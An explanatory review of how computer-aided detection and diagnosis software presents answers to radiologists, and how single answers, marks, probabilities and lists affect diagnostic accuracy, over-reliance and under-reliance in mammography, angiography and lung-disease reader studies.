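# Showing radiologists several computer-generated answers instead of one: effects on accuracy and appropriate trust

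## How computer aids present answers to radiologists, and how trust in them is measured

Radiologists are doctors who diagnose disease from medical images, such as X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Since the late 1990s, many have used software that analyses the same images and displays its own findings. The software may display one answer, such as "malignant", or several, such as a handful of marks, a percentage for each of a dozen diseases, or a list of diagnoses in order of likelihood. This choice could affect how often radiologists using the software reach the right diagnosis and how well they tell good output from bad.

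### Detection aids and diagnosis aids

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks places on an image that may be abnormal, so that the radiologist does not overlook them. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the tools for breast screening, which have been available since 1998. The radiologist looks at each region marked on the mammogram, then decides whether it looks like cancer and whether to recall the woman for further tests.

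Computer-aided diagnosis software helps radiologists judge what a suspicious structure is. The radiologist usually picks out the structure and the software then evaluates it, according to the trade outlet Health Imaging's summary of a review by Wiard Jorritsma and colleagues (2015). The output may be a verdict of benign or malignant, a likelihood of malignancy, or the name of a disease. Many writers use "CAD" for both detection and diagnosis software, and some current products do both, marking a lung nodule and estimating the chance that it is cancer.

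### When the radiologist sees the output

A radiologist can read the image unaided, form an opinion, then switch on the software's display and revise the opinion if the display gives reason to. Alternatively, the output is on the screen from the start, and the radiologist reads it together with the image. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, judged that reading the image unaided first protects better against bias, while reading both together saves time. They also doubted that people keep to the first procedure when nothing in the workplace enforces it.

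An on-request display hides the computer's answer until the radiologist clicks on a region or asks for an opinion, so a radiologist who has no doubts may never see it.

Some screening programmes also use the software as an independent reader in place of one of two radiologists. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists this use alongside triage and decision support. With this arrangement, radiologists see the software's assessment only when they discuss a case that one of the readers has flagged.

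The comparison of displays depends on when radiologists see the computer's answers. A radiologist who has already settled on a diagnosis can use a list to check it, but one who sees the list first may treat it as the full set of options.

### Five displays

The table shows what each display might look like for one invented case, a patient with a lesion in the brain.

| Display | What the radiologist sees | What can change from case to case |
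|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Glioblastoma | The answer |
| Several marks | Three symbols on the image, one over the lesion and two elsewhere | The number of marks and their places |
| Probability per disease | Glioblastoma 55%, metastasis 25%, lymphoma 12%, abscess 8% | The percentages |
| Ranked list (top 3) | 1. Glioblastoma, 2. Metastasis, 3. Lymphoma | The diseases and their order |
| Prediction set | Glioblastoma or metastasis | The diseases and how many there are |

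Marks differ from the other formats because they show where to look and several can be right at once. In a ranked list, usually only one entry can be right, since a single lesion usually has one diagnosis. Probabilities can be given for competing diagnoses or for findings that occur together. For the brain lesion above, they add up to 100%, but a chest X-ray can show fluid, an enlarged heart and a fracture together, and software for chest X-rays commonly gives each finding an independent percentage. A prediction set contains more answers when the model's uncertainty is higher. Its designers set its size with conformal prediction, a method that makes sure that, on average, a chosen share of the sets contain the right answer.

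Lists and sets of answers can help only where many diagnoses are possible. For a yes-or-no question, a list that contains both "cancer" and "no cancer" is always right because it covers every possible answer, so it gives the radiologist no information. Software for such questions can instead add a score to a single answer, such as a 70% chance of cancer, which already implies a 30% chance of no cancer.

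### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the radiologist correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the radiologist correctly clears. In breast screening, sensitivity is the proportion of cancers that lead to a recall, and specificity is the proportion of normal cases that do not. It is easy to raise either one by lowering the other. For example, a radiologist who recalled every woman would have perfect sensitivity and a specificity of zero.

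The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve summarises this trade-off. The reader or the software scores each case for suspicion. An analyst moves the cut-off for calling a case positive from the highest score to the lowest and plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at each step. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an area of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

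Questions with many possible diagnoses need a different measure. Top-1 accuracy is how often the model's first answer is right, and top-k accuracy is how often the right answer is among the first k. Coverage is the share of cases in which the display contains the right answer, so for a list of fixed length it is the same as top-k accuracy. Adding entries to a model's list never lowers coverage, so developers can raise it by lengthening the list, regardless of how the extra entries affect the radiologist.

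### Trust and reliance

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as the property of the system that justifies that attitude. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. In a typical item, the radiologist rates their agreement with the statement "this model is trustworthy" on a scale from 1 to 5.

Reliance is behaviour that researchers observe in the radiologist's decisions. The simplest measure is adherence, which is how often the final answer matches the aid's. Adherence alone can mislead because it includes cases where the radiologist already had the same answer in mind, so careful experiments record an answer before and after the display appears. It also has to be judged against the aid's accuracy, since 90% adherence is excellent with an aid that is nearly always right but alarming with one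 that is wrong a third of the time. Researchers therefore need to report adherence separately for cases where the aid is right and cases where it is wrong. Rejecting a correct answer from the aid is under-reliance, and following a wrong one is over-reliance.

Alberdi and colleagues cite experiments outside radiology in which people's stated trust in a tool strongly predicted how often they used it, though frequent use is not the same as use in the right cases. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, complain that researchers often use overall trust ratings to judge whether trust is well matched to a system, without relating those ratings to evidence of how the system performs. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes well-matched reliance as a way of working in which the doctor forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one item of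 evidence and looks into any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as one end of a continuum and does not claim to have observed doctors who fit it.

Adherence is harder to define when an aid shows several answers. If the correct answer is third on the list, a radiologist who picks the first entry and one who picks the third have both followed the aid, but only the latter is right. Counting both as "adherence to the list" would hide this difference, so it is better to measure how often the radiologist's final answer is correct.

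### A formula for the radiologist and the aid together

Let c be the chance that the display contains the truth. Let s be the chance that the reader then ends on the truth, and r the chance that the reader finds the truth when the display lacks it. Then:

**team accuracy = c·s + (1 − c)·r**

Every case falls under one of the two terms, so the formula holds for any reader and any display. Strigini and colleagues wrote the same equation in terms of failures, using the chance that a reader misses a cancer the software has marked and the chance that a reader misses one it has not.

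A list can include the correct answer more often than a single answer does and still lower radiologists' accuracy. In an invented example, a model's first answer is right in 70% of cases. Radiologists who see only that answer settle on it 90% of the time when it is right, and find the correct answer themselves in 40% of the cases where it is wrong. Their accuracy is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.75. When the same model shows a list, the list contains the correct answer in 85% of cases. Radiologists choose the correct answer 78% of the time when it is listed and 30% of the time when it is not, so their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.708. With the other rates unchanged, the list would beat the single answer only if radiologists chose the correct answer more than about 83% of the time when it was listed.

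Dividing 100 such cases into three groups shows where the loss comes from. In 15 cases, the correct answer is on the list but not first. If radiologists pick it out in 60% of these, they get 9 right, which is 3 more than the 6 they would have got right after seeing a single wrong answer. In 70 cases, the model's first answer is right, but some radiologists choose another answer from the list. Their accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, so they get between 5 and 6 fewer cases right. In the remaining 15 cases, the correct answer is not on the list, and radiologists get 1 or 2 fewer right because some assume the list is complete. Overall, they get about 4 fewer cases right with the list than with a single answer.

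Suppose also that these radiologists score 0.65 with no aid. An experiment comparing the list with no aid would correctly show a gain of about 6 points, but it would not show that a single answer gains 10. Most experiments on lists have this design, so they can show that a list helps, but not that it helps more than a single answer.

Averages can also be misleading, because software may help readers much more with some cancers than with others. Strigini and colleagues illustrated this with numbers they chose to be realistic in size. On easy cancers, the reader succeeds 86% of the time when the software marks the cancer and 82% when it does not. On difficult ones, the figures are 60% and 10%. Cutting the software's misses tenfold on the easy cases, which make up nine in ten, lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because a mark raises the reader's chance of success on those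 cases by just 4 percentage points. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers the overall miss rate to 17.1%. A list of answers adds coverage in cases where the model's first answer is wrong. Many of those cases are probably hard for people too, so the added coverage should help more there, as long as radiologists can recognise the right answer in the list.

Strigini and colleagues also warned that s and r may shift when the aid changes, for instance because readers grow less attentive as the software improves. A developer can measure c on a computer overnight, but measuring s and r requires a new experiment with readers for each display.

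### Jorritsma's proposals and a later test

Jorritsma and colleagues examined trust in 2015, when the software was far weaker than it is now. They treated the radiologist and the software as a diagnostic team, much like two radiologists reading the same images. According to Health Imaging, they found that such teams perform worse than expected from how the radiologist and the software each perform alone, and that an important reason is that radiologists trust the software too much or too little. Radiologists who trust a useful aid too little don't get its full benefit, while those who trust it too much make errors they would not have made alone.

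They made four proposals:

- a confidence rating for each mark or decision;
- a general explanation of how the software works and where it tends to fail;
- the software's reasons in the individual case;
- its past performance, by type of lesion.

The proposals Health Imaging describes do not include showing several answers. The confidence rating comes closest, since a radiologist can infer from a low rating that another answer may be right, but not which one. Jorritsma and colleagues acknowledged that, for these proposals, "all evidence to date is circumstantial".

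Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tested ideas close to two of the four. Twenty radiologists, three of them still in training, each assessed seven chest CT scans for lung nodules, first alone and then with the software's findings. All began with a tutorial on the software's abilities and common errors, which for half the group included questions and feedback. Half also saw a list of each nodule's features, such as size and margin, which was presented as the software's reasons for its verdict but had been written by two expert radiologists. Everyone saw a confidence level, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of showing one.

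The tutorials raised scores from 5.7 to 8.6 on an 11-question test of what the software could and could not do. Seeing the reasons unexpectedly lowered radiologists' trust, as measured by the questionnaire, while trust did not change significantly among those who did not see them. Some participants had noticed that the software gave different predictions for nodules with the same listed features. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in reliance, measured by how often they changed their assessments after seeing the output. A study of this size could have missed a difference.

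The software had a small effect on accuracy. The radiologists gave the correct follow-up advice in 94 of 140 assessments alone and in 100 with the software. They changed their advice only 12 times, correcting seven wrong answers and making one right answer wrong.

Confidence ratings, the first of Jorritsma's proposals, are popular, but Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note that little research has examined how people's decisions change when the ratings match the system's real accuracy well or badly.

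### Over-reliance on a single answer

In a 2024 statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, and of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject information because it comes from a machine. Radiologists have shown signs of both with displays that give one answer or one score.

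The best-known evidence of over-reliance comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

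| Experience of the reader | Correct rating when the suggestion was right (s) | Correct rating when it was wrong (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to s but more than doubled r. However, the very experienced group had only five members, and they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The comparison covers only readings with right or wrong suggestions, not unaided readings, so we can't tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

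In an experiment from July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers assess 60 screening cases without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial product that displays marks and scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Readers also spent less time looking at these cases when they used it. So r depends on the display as well as the radiologist's skill, and a display that lacks the correct answer can push r well below the unaided level. False marks did not cause similar harm in this small study. On normal cases where the software had marked something, specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

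Some training may protect radiologists from being misled by wrong computer output. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading risk estimates nearly halved the accuracy of junior radiology residents on malignant breast cases, while accuracy remained stable among senior residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation.

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists several safeguards that Dratsch suggested. One was to show the probability of each possible output, so radiologists would see several answers instead of a single category. The experiment did not include such a display.

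### Under-reliance, and how reliance changes with use

The evidence of under-reliance comes from routine screening in Sweden. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which ran from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system each assessed the mammograms of 54,991 women. When any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists met to decide whether to recall her. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a 2025 analysis of the trial by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute and colleagues. The radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist and 4.6% of those flagged by only the AI. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by only one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by only the AI.

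The 22% may partly reflect selection, because a panel that recalls few women will tend to choose those with the most suspicious images. Multiplying the two rates for each group avoids this problem. The discussions led to a cancer diagnosis in about 1 in 100 of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with about 1 in 200 of those flagged by a single radiologist. The AI's flags therefore deserved at least as much attention as a colleague's, but they led to a recall a third as often. Distrust may explain this, but Dembrower and colleagues acknowledged that the signs only the AI picked up may also be less obvious to the human eye. To know whether the radiologists dismissed real cancers, the team still had to count how many of these women were diagnosed before their next screening.

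Reliance also changes as radiologists get used to a system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed one product over years of routine use at an American hospital system, which introduced it between 2019 and 2022. The software looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. It answers yes or no, and a yes comes with an orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious area. Over the whole period, radiologists agreed with 84% of the positive results and 97% of the negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off.

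The radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the software was usually right, stopped checking, or felt pressure from their institution to go along with the alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because their data show whether the radiologist and software agreed but not who was right. If the findings that radiologists used to reject were real clots, s rose, whereas r fell if they were false alarms. Radiologists also differed widely. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected practically none of the software's positive results, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more.

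## Several marks on one image: detection aids in mammography and angiography

A detection aid gives several answers by marking several places on the same image. Unlike rival diagnoses, several marks can be right at once. On most screening mammograms, there is no cancer to find, so every mark is wrong. The radiologist must therefore judge each mark separately.

A radiologist may treat an unmarked region as cleared, but the absence of a mark means only that nothing there scored high enough for the software to mark it.

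### From scores to marks

Detection software picks out candidate regions, scores each for how suspicious it looks, and marks every region that scores above a threshold. On a mammogram, the candidates are mostly masses, which look like dense patches, and microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Lowering the threshold makes the software mark more of the real lesions but also more normal tissue. Developers plot this trade-off as a free-response ROC curve, which shows the share of lesions marked against the average number of false marks per image. For lung nodules, they can use conformal prediction to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee.

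In *Computer-aided detection schemes*, Zheng, Leader and colleagues (2004) measured the trade-off between finding masses and making false marks on 500 cases of four images each, 300 of which contained a malignant mass. The software marked at most 97% of the masses, with 3.3 false marks per image, or about 13 per woman. With a stricter threshold, it marked 79%, with 0.4 false marks per image, or between one and two per woman.

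They then capped the number of marks per case, much as a ranked list stops after k entries. With at most two marks per case, false marks fell from 0.4 to 0.21 per image, or by about 380 over the 2,000 images, while the number of masses marked fell only from 237 to 220. When they kept a cap but lowered the threshold, the software again marked 79% of the masses, now with 0.3 false marks per image. No radiologists took part, so these figures describe the software's coverage, not how readers would have used the marks.

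False marks far outnumber cancers in screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, a 2008 British experiment by Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, used software set to make about 2.5 false marks per woman. At that rate, 1,000 women would have about 2,500 false marks and fewer than ten cancers. Radiologists therefore have to dismiss almost everything the software marks. The 2009 review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

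### More marks, worse reading

Zheng's group tested the effect on readers in 2001, in *Soft-Copy Mammographic Readings with Different Computer-assisted Detection Cuing Environments*. Seven radiologists read 209 digitized mammograms in five display modes. One had no marks, and the other four combined a software sensitivity of 90% or 50% with 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

Radiologists were significantly more accurate with the best marks (90% sensitivity and 0.5 false marks per image) than with none. Their accuracy fell as the marks got worse. The two modes with 90% sensitivity marked the same share of lesions (c in the formula for team accuracy) and differed only in the number of false marks. The extra false marks could therefore only have affected accuracy through s and r, the reader's success on marked and unmarked lesions.

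False marks impaired the detection of masses more, while low software sensitivity impaired the detection of microcalcifications more. This is likely because normal dense tissue can look like a mass, which makes a false mark on it convincing, whereas microcalcifications are easy to overlook but easy to recognise once marked. Radiologists also missed more of the unmarked lesions when the software was less sensitive or made more false marks.

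Marks can also make radiologists more likely to recall women in general. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old screening cases, 31 of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 82% of the cancer-free cases at least once. With the marks, the radiologists identified 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the cancer-free cases instead of 17%, and all 19 recalled more of these cases. They may therefore have found some of the extra cancers simply because they recalled more women.

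### Regions without a mark

The risk that radiologists will treat an unmarked region as cleared was known early on. The US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before seeing the software's marks, and *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* adds that they must not disregard a finding just because the software has not marked it.

Patient Care Online describes an experiment by Stephen Taplin and colleagues with 341 mammograms taken between 1996 and 1998. When the detection software left a visible lesion unmarked, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read without the software. Taplin suggested that they may have been trusting the software's interpretation over their own. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) similarly found that people in a laboratory search task were more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the mark.

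The appearance of the marks may be part of the cause. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out that bright symbols drawn over the image capture attention, which may make over-reliance worse, and hide some of the tissue underneath. More accurate software does not remove the problem, since it still misses some cancers, and readers in the July 2026 mammography experiment often missed those cancers too.

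But simple comparisons of marked and unmarked cancers exaggerate the effect. The readers in Gilbert's experiment recalled 82% of the cancers with a mark in the right place and only 15% of the others. Doctors diagnosed many of the others years after the mammogram, which may have shown little or no sign of them. Only a comparison with unaided reading of the same cases, like Taplin's, can show that a missing mark misled anyone.

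### Marks on request

Samulski, Hupse and colleagues, a Dutch group, took a different approach to false marks in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010). They argued that radiologists often miss a cancer because they see it and judge it harmless, rather than overlooking it. Pointing out such a lesion does little good, but a second opinion on it might help. They therefore built a workstation that showed the software's findings only on request. When a radiologist clicked on a region where the software had found something, the workstation outlined the region in a colour between yellow and red and showed a score for how likely it was to be malignant.

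Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with experience of reading mammograms assessed 120 cases with and without this aid. Forty of the cases contained a cancerous mass that the original screening had missed. Mean sensitivity was 25.1% without the aid and 34.8% with it. Both figures are low partly because they are averages over false-alarm rates between 0 and 10%, the range in which screening radiologists usually work. Reading took about 85 seconds per case without the aid and 86 with it.

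Because the display hid the software's marks, and readers would never see many of the false ones, the researchers could use a much lower threshold. They set it to produce two false regions per normal image, about four times the usual rate for masses. On average, readers left half of the 546 false regions unclicked but only 5 of the 41 true ones. Those 5 reflect a drawback of the method, which gives a reader no help with a lesion that the reader does not notice.

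Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, whose mean sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists' mean rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four got worse. Samulski and colleagues also calculated the sensitivity that would have resulted from taking a weighted average of the reader's score and the software's at each place the reader reported. This was 32.7% for the radiologists, higher than they achieved using the aid themselves, and 33.0% for the non-radiologists, lower than they achieved with it. Four radiologists are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern would fit experts giving too little weight to a useful second opinion.

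That experiment compared marks on request with no aid. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared them with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents each read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, twice. In one reading, ordinary marks appeared after the reader had recorded an unaided assessment, which the reader could then revise. In the other, the marks stayed hidden until the reader clicked. The study measured accuracy as the area under a version of the ROC curve that counts a detection only if the reader points to the right place, limited to false-alarm rates below 20%. The area was 0.57 both without aid and with ordinary marks, and 0.62 with marks on request.

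This is one of the few experiments to compare two ways of presenting the same software's findings, but the displays differed in other ways besides whether the marks were hidden. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, only the marks shown on request had scores. Readers could also consult the scores while they were still deciding. Hupse's group thought the scores were important because readers looked more closely when a score conflicted with their impression.

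The two displays may also have covered different numbers of cancers. AuntMinnieEurope gives a sensitivity of 84% (67 of 80 cancers) for ordinary marks and 91% (73 of 80) for marks on request. It attributes these figures to the readers, but an average over 12 people would rarely be a whole number of cancers, so the figures more likely describe how many cancers the software marked in each mode. If so, the on-request display also had a higher c, which its lower threshold made possible.

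### Graded and yes-or-no marks

A yes-or-no mark looks the same whether a region's score barely passes the threshold or far exceeds it, while a graded mark shows the score as a number, colour or size. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) summarises a 2016 laboratory experiment in which Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe compared the two kinds. Non-experts searched for clusters of dots in a particular colour. The graded aid outlined both targets and decoys, in a colour that showed how likely each was to be a target. People found more targets with the graded aid than with yes-or-no marks.

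Gilbert's experiment used real mammograms, and the size of each mark depended on its score. Eight experienced readers each looked at the films unaided before looking at the marks. The table shows how often they recommended a recall. Its figures for cancers include only those with a mark in the right place.

| Largest mark | Normal cases recalled | Cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, small | 5% (14 of 275) | 71% (17 of 24) |
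| Mass, large | 10% (19 of 197) | 94% (49 of 52) |
| Calcification, small | 3% (2 of 72) | 79% (11 of 14) |
| Calcification, large | 45% (5 of 11) | 68% (13 of 19) |

Readers recalled more of the cases with large marks, except for cancers that appeared only as calcifications. This held for normal cases as well as cancers, so a large false mark may have been more misleading than a small one. But the software puts large marks on regions that look suspicious, and many of those would have worried the readers even without a mark. Gilbert and colleagues had no group that saw the same marks in a uniform size, so they could not separate the effect of a mark's size from that of the tissue beneath it.

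Du-Crow's own experiments tracked the eye movements of just over 40 laypeople as they looked for real clusters of microcalcifications inserted into artificial backgrounds. A click brought up a mark, if there was one, with a confidence value from 1 to 100. The aid made no significant difference to the share of clusters people found (67.3% without it and 65.7% with it), the number of false alarms or how much of the image they looked at.

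People were more likely to report a cluster when its confidence value was higher. But the researchers had given high values to the clusters that earlier participants found most easily without help, and had assigned values to the false marks at random from the same distribution. The values were therefore highest where people least needed help, and could not help them tell true marks from false ones. This and the participants' inexperience probably explain much of the difference from the Dutch results. After clicking, people typically accepted 93% of the true marks and 71% of the false ones.

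In a second experiment, another 43 people saw a score from 1 to 10 below half of the images, showing how likely the image was to contain a cluster anywhere. They spent longer on images with high scores and reported more clusters that were not there, over a third more at scores above 7. They judged marked regions mainly by the confidence shown for the mark and largely ignored the overall score, but a high overall score made them more suspicious of unmarked regions.

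### False findings on brain angiograms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied false marks using a commercial AI product. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Radiologists look for aneurysms on images of the arteries made by magnetic resonance (MR) angiography, but normal loops and branching points can look very similar.

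Nine radiologists assessed 20 examinations once with the AI's findings and once without, at least four weeks apart. Ten of the examinations had at least one false finding, which the radiologists did not know. To build trust, the researchers had first shown them five examples in which the AI was right. The researchers also told them to look at the AI's findings before the original images, the reverse of the usual order for mammograms.

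The radiologists rated each artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Each level of experience had three readers, so each level produced 30 ratings of the places the AI had wrongly marked.

| Experience | Rated "certainly no aneurysm" without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with up to a year of neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
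| Board-certified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Most of the ratings that went up were for arteries that the same reader had confidently called normal without the AI. The residents also recommended a follow-up MR scan for 21 of the 30 false findings, compared with 9 when they read the same places unaided.

Yet the residents also had the most room to improve, and their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few cases the drop was not statistically significant. The neuroradiologists had little room to improve and did not get worse. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

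Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common aneurysms are. About 2% of people have one. Kim and colleagues cite 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity as typical for such software. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and wrongly flag about 162 of the other 980, so roughly nine in ten flagged people would not have an aneurysm. But in the experiment, half of the flagged cases contained only correct findings. A resident who follows up most false findings would cause many unnecessary scans in routine practice.

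Experience may also explain why false marks did no similar harm in the July 2026 mammography experiment. Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action* that its ten readers had a median of 14 years' experience. But experience does not remove every pressure to follow a mark. Two of Kim's radiologists said fear of legal consequences would make them feel obliged to follow up a finding they doubted. Many of Kim's readers assumed that a commercial product must be highly sensitive and worried little about what it might miss. Kim's experiment did not test whether they overlooked aneurysms that the AI had left unmarked.

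### Scored marks in current mammography software

Current mammography products often grade their marks. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents used one that highlights suspicious regions and classes the case as low, medium or high suspicion. Another, illustrated in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, gives each region a numerical score and shows the highest-risk regions in red and intermediate-risk regions in yellow. It marks soft-tissue lesions with circles and calcifications with diamonds.

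In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tested this kind of display with 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the AI than without it, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025). The study compared AI-supported reading with unaided reading, so it cannot show whether the scores add anything to plain marks.

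Showing the marks only in uncertain cases may work as well as always showing them. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, an October 2026 reader study, reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.830 for unaided radiologists, 0.840 with AI assistance and 0.843 when the AI assisted only in uncertain cases. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither arrangement was clearly better. After seeing the AI's findings, radiologists added about seven lesions per 100 breasts to their reports, most often calcifications.

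False marks are still common in some settings, and readers do not correct all of them. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), 304 of the 420 lesions the AI detected were false positives. The second reader corrected 63% of the errors on large benign calcifications and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of those on benign masses. This fits the 2001 finding that false marks interfere most with the detection of masses.

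Marks may also slow readers down. In the July 2026 experiment, readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none, according to AuntMinnie. Some of that difference is probably due to the images, because software tends to mark more places on a complicated mammogram.

Larger trials show that screening with modern AI can find more cancers without more false alarms, unlike the marks in the 2003 study. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 106,000 women. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial compared whole screening procedures, so it does not separate the effect of the marks from that of the rest of the procedure.

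This stronger software reopens the question Hupse's group raised about when to show marks. According to RSNA, Gommers and colleagues were running further reader studies in 2025 to compare showing AI information as soon as a case is opened with showing it on request. They were also working on ways to predict when the AI is unsure, so that radiologists would see its output only when it is likely to help.

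## A probability for every disease: from interstitial lung disease to chest X-ray findings

In the late 1990s, researchers at the University of Chicago built an aid that gave radiologists a likelihood for each of 11 lung diseases. Unlike detection aids, which show radiologists where to look and leave the diagnosis to them, it marked nothing on the image. More than two decades later, a team led by economists ran a far larger experiment, in which radiologists saw an AI model's percentages for many findings on a chest X-ray. Both aids gave a probability for each condition, but only the Chicago aid offered alternative answers to one question.

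### Eleven interstitial lung diseases

Interstitial lung diseases inflame or scar lung tissue. Many look alike on a chest X-ray, so a radiologist often has several candidates in mind. The Chicago aid was an artificial neural network, a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Its 26 inputs were 10 clinical parameters (facts about the patient) and 16 radiologic findings (features of the X-ray). It had 11 outputs, one for each disease.

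In *Effect of an artificial neural network on radiologists' performance* (1999), Ashizawa and colleagues had four attending physicians and four residents view 33 chest X-rays, three for each disease, with and without the network's likelihoods. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.826 without the likelihoods and 0.911 with them, a statistically significant gain.

In these studies, the area reflects how well a reader's ratings separate the right disease from the wrong ones, not how often the reader's first choice is right. A reader who moves the right disease from fifth place to second increases the area but still names a wrong disease first.

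A set of 33 cases with equal numbers of each disease also doesn't reflect the mix of diseases seen in a hospital. Abe and colleagues addressed this in *Artificial neural networks (ANNs) for differential diagnosis of interstitial lung disease* (2004) by testing the network on 96 consecutive patients. Five radiologists rated the findings on all 96 X-rays, and the network reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.85 from their ratings. But the reader test used only 30 selected cases. For each case, the five radiologists marked their confidence in all 11 diseases, without and with the network's output.

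*Computer-aided Diagnosis in Interstitial Lung Disease*, by Ashizawa, Katsuragawa and Hayashi, describes a Japanese version for high-resolution CT that Fukushima and colleagues published in 2004. It kept the 10 clinical parameters and the same number of diseases but used 23 CT features. After rating the features, eight radiologists viewed the scans without the output and then with it.

| Study | Readers | Cases in the reader test | Area without the output | Area with the output |
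|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, 1999 | 8 | 33 | 0.826 | 0.911 |
| Chest X-ray, 2004 | 5 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| CT, 2004 | 8 | Drawn from 130 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

All three gains were statistically significant. The CT readers improved even though they had little room to do so and the network's own average area, 0.956, was lower than theirs. Part of their gain may have come from a second look at the scans, since they always read them unaided first.

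These averages combine readers of different skill. In Abe's study, the spread around the average narrowed from 0.11 to 0.06 when readers saw the computer output, which suggests that the weaker readers gained most. The study had only five readers, so this evidence is weak.

### A second opinion from the reader's own findings

*Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Medical Imaging* (Doi, 2007) describes computer output as a second opinion for the radiologist. A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. The Chicago network's was not, because the network worked from radiologists' ratings of the findings instead of analysing the image itself. In the CT study, each radiologist saw likelihoods based on their own ratings.

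If a radiologist overlooked a sign of disease, the network therefore calculated its likelihoods from findings that left it out. The network could correct errors in inferring disease from the findings, such as giving too little weight to a clinical detail, but not errors in reading the image. Agreement between the radiologist and the network was thus weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had each examined the image.

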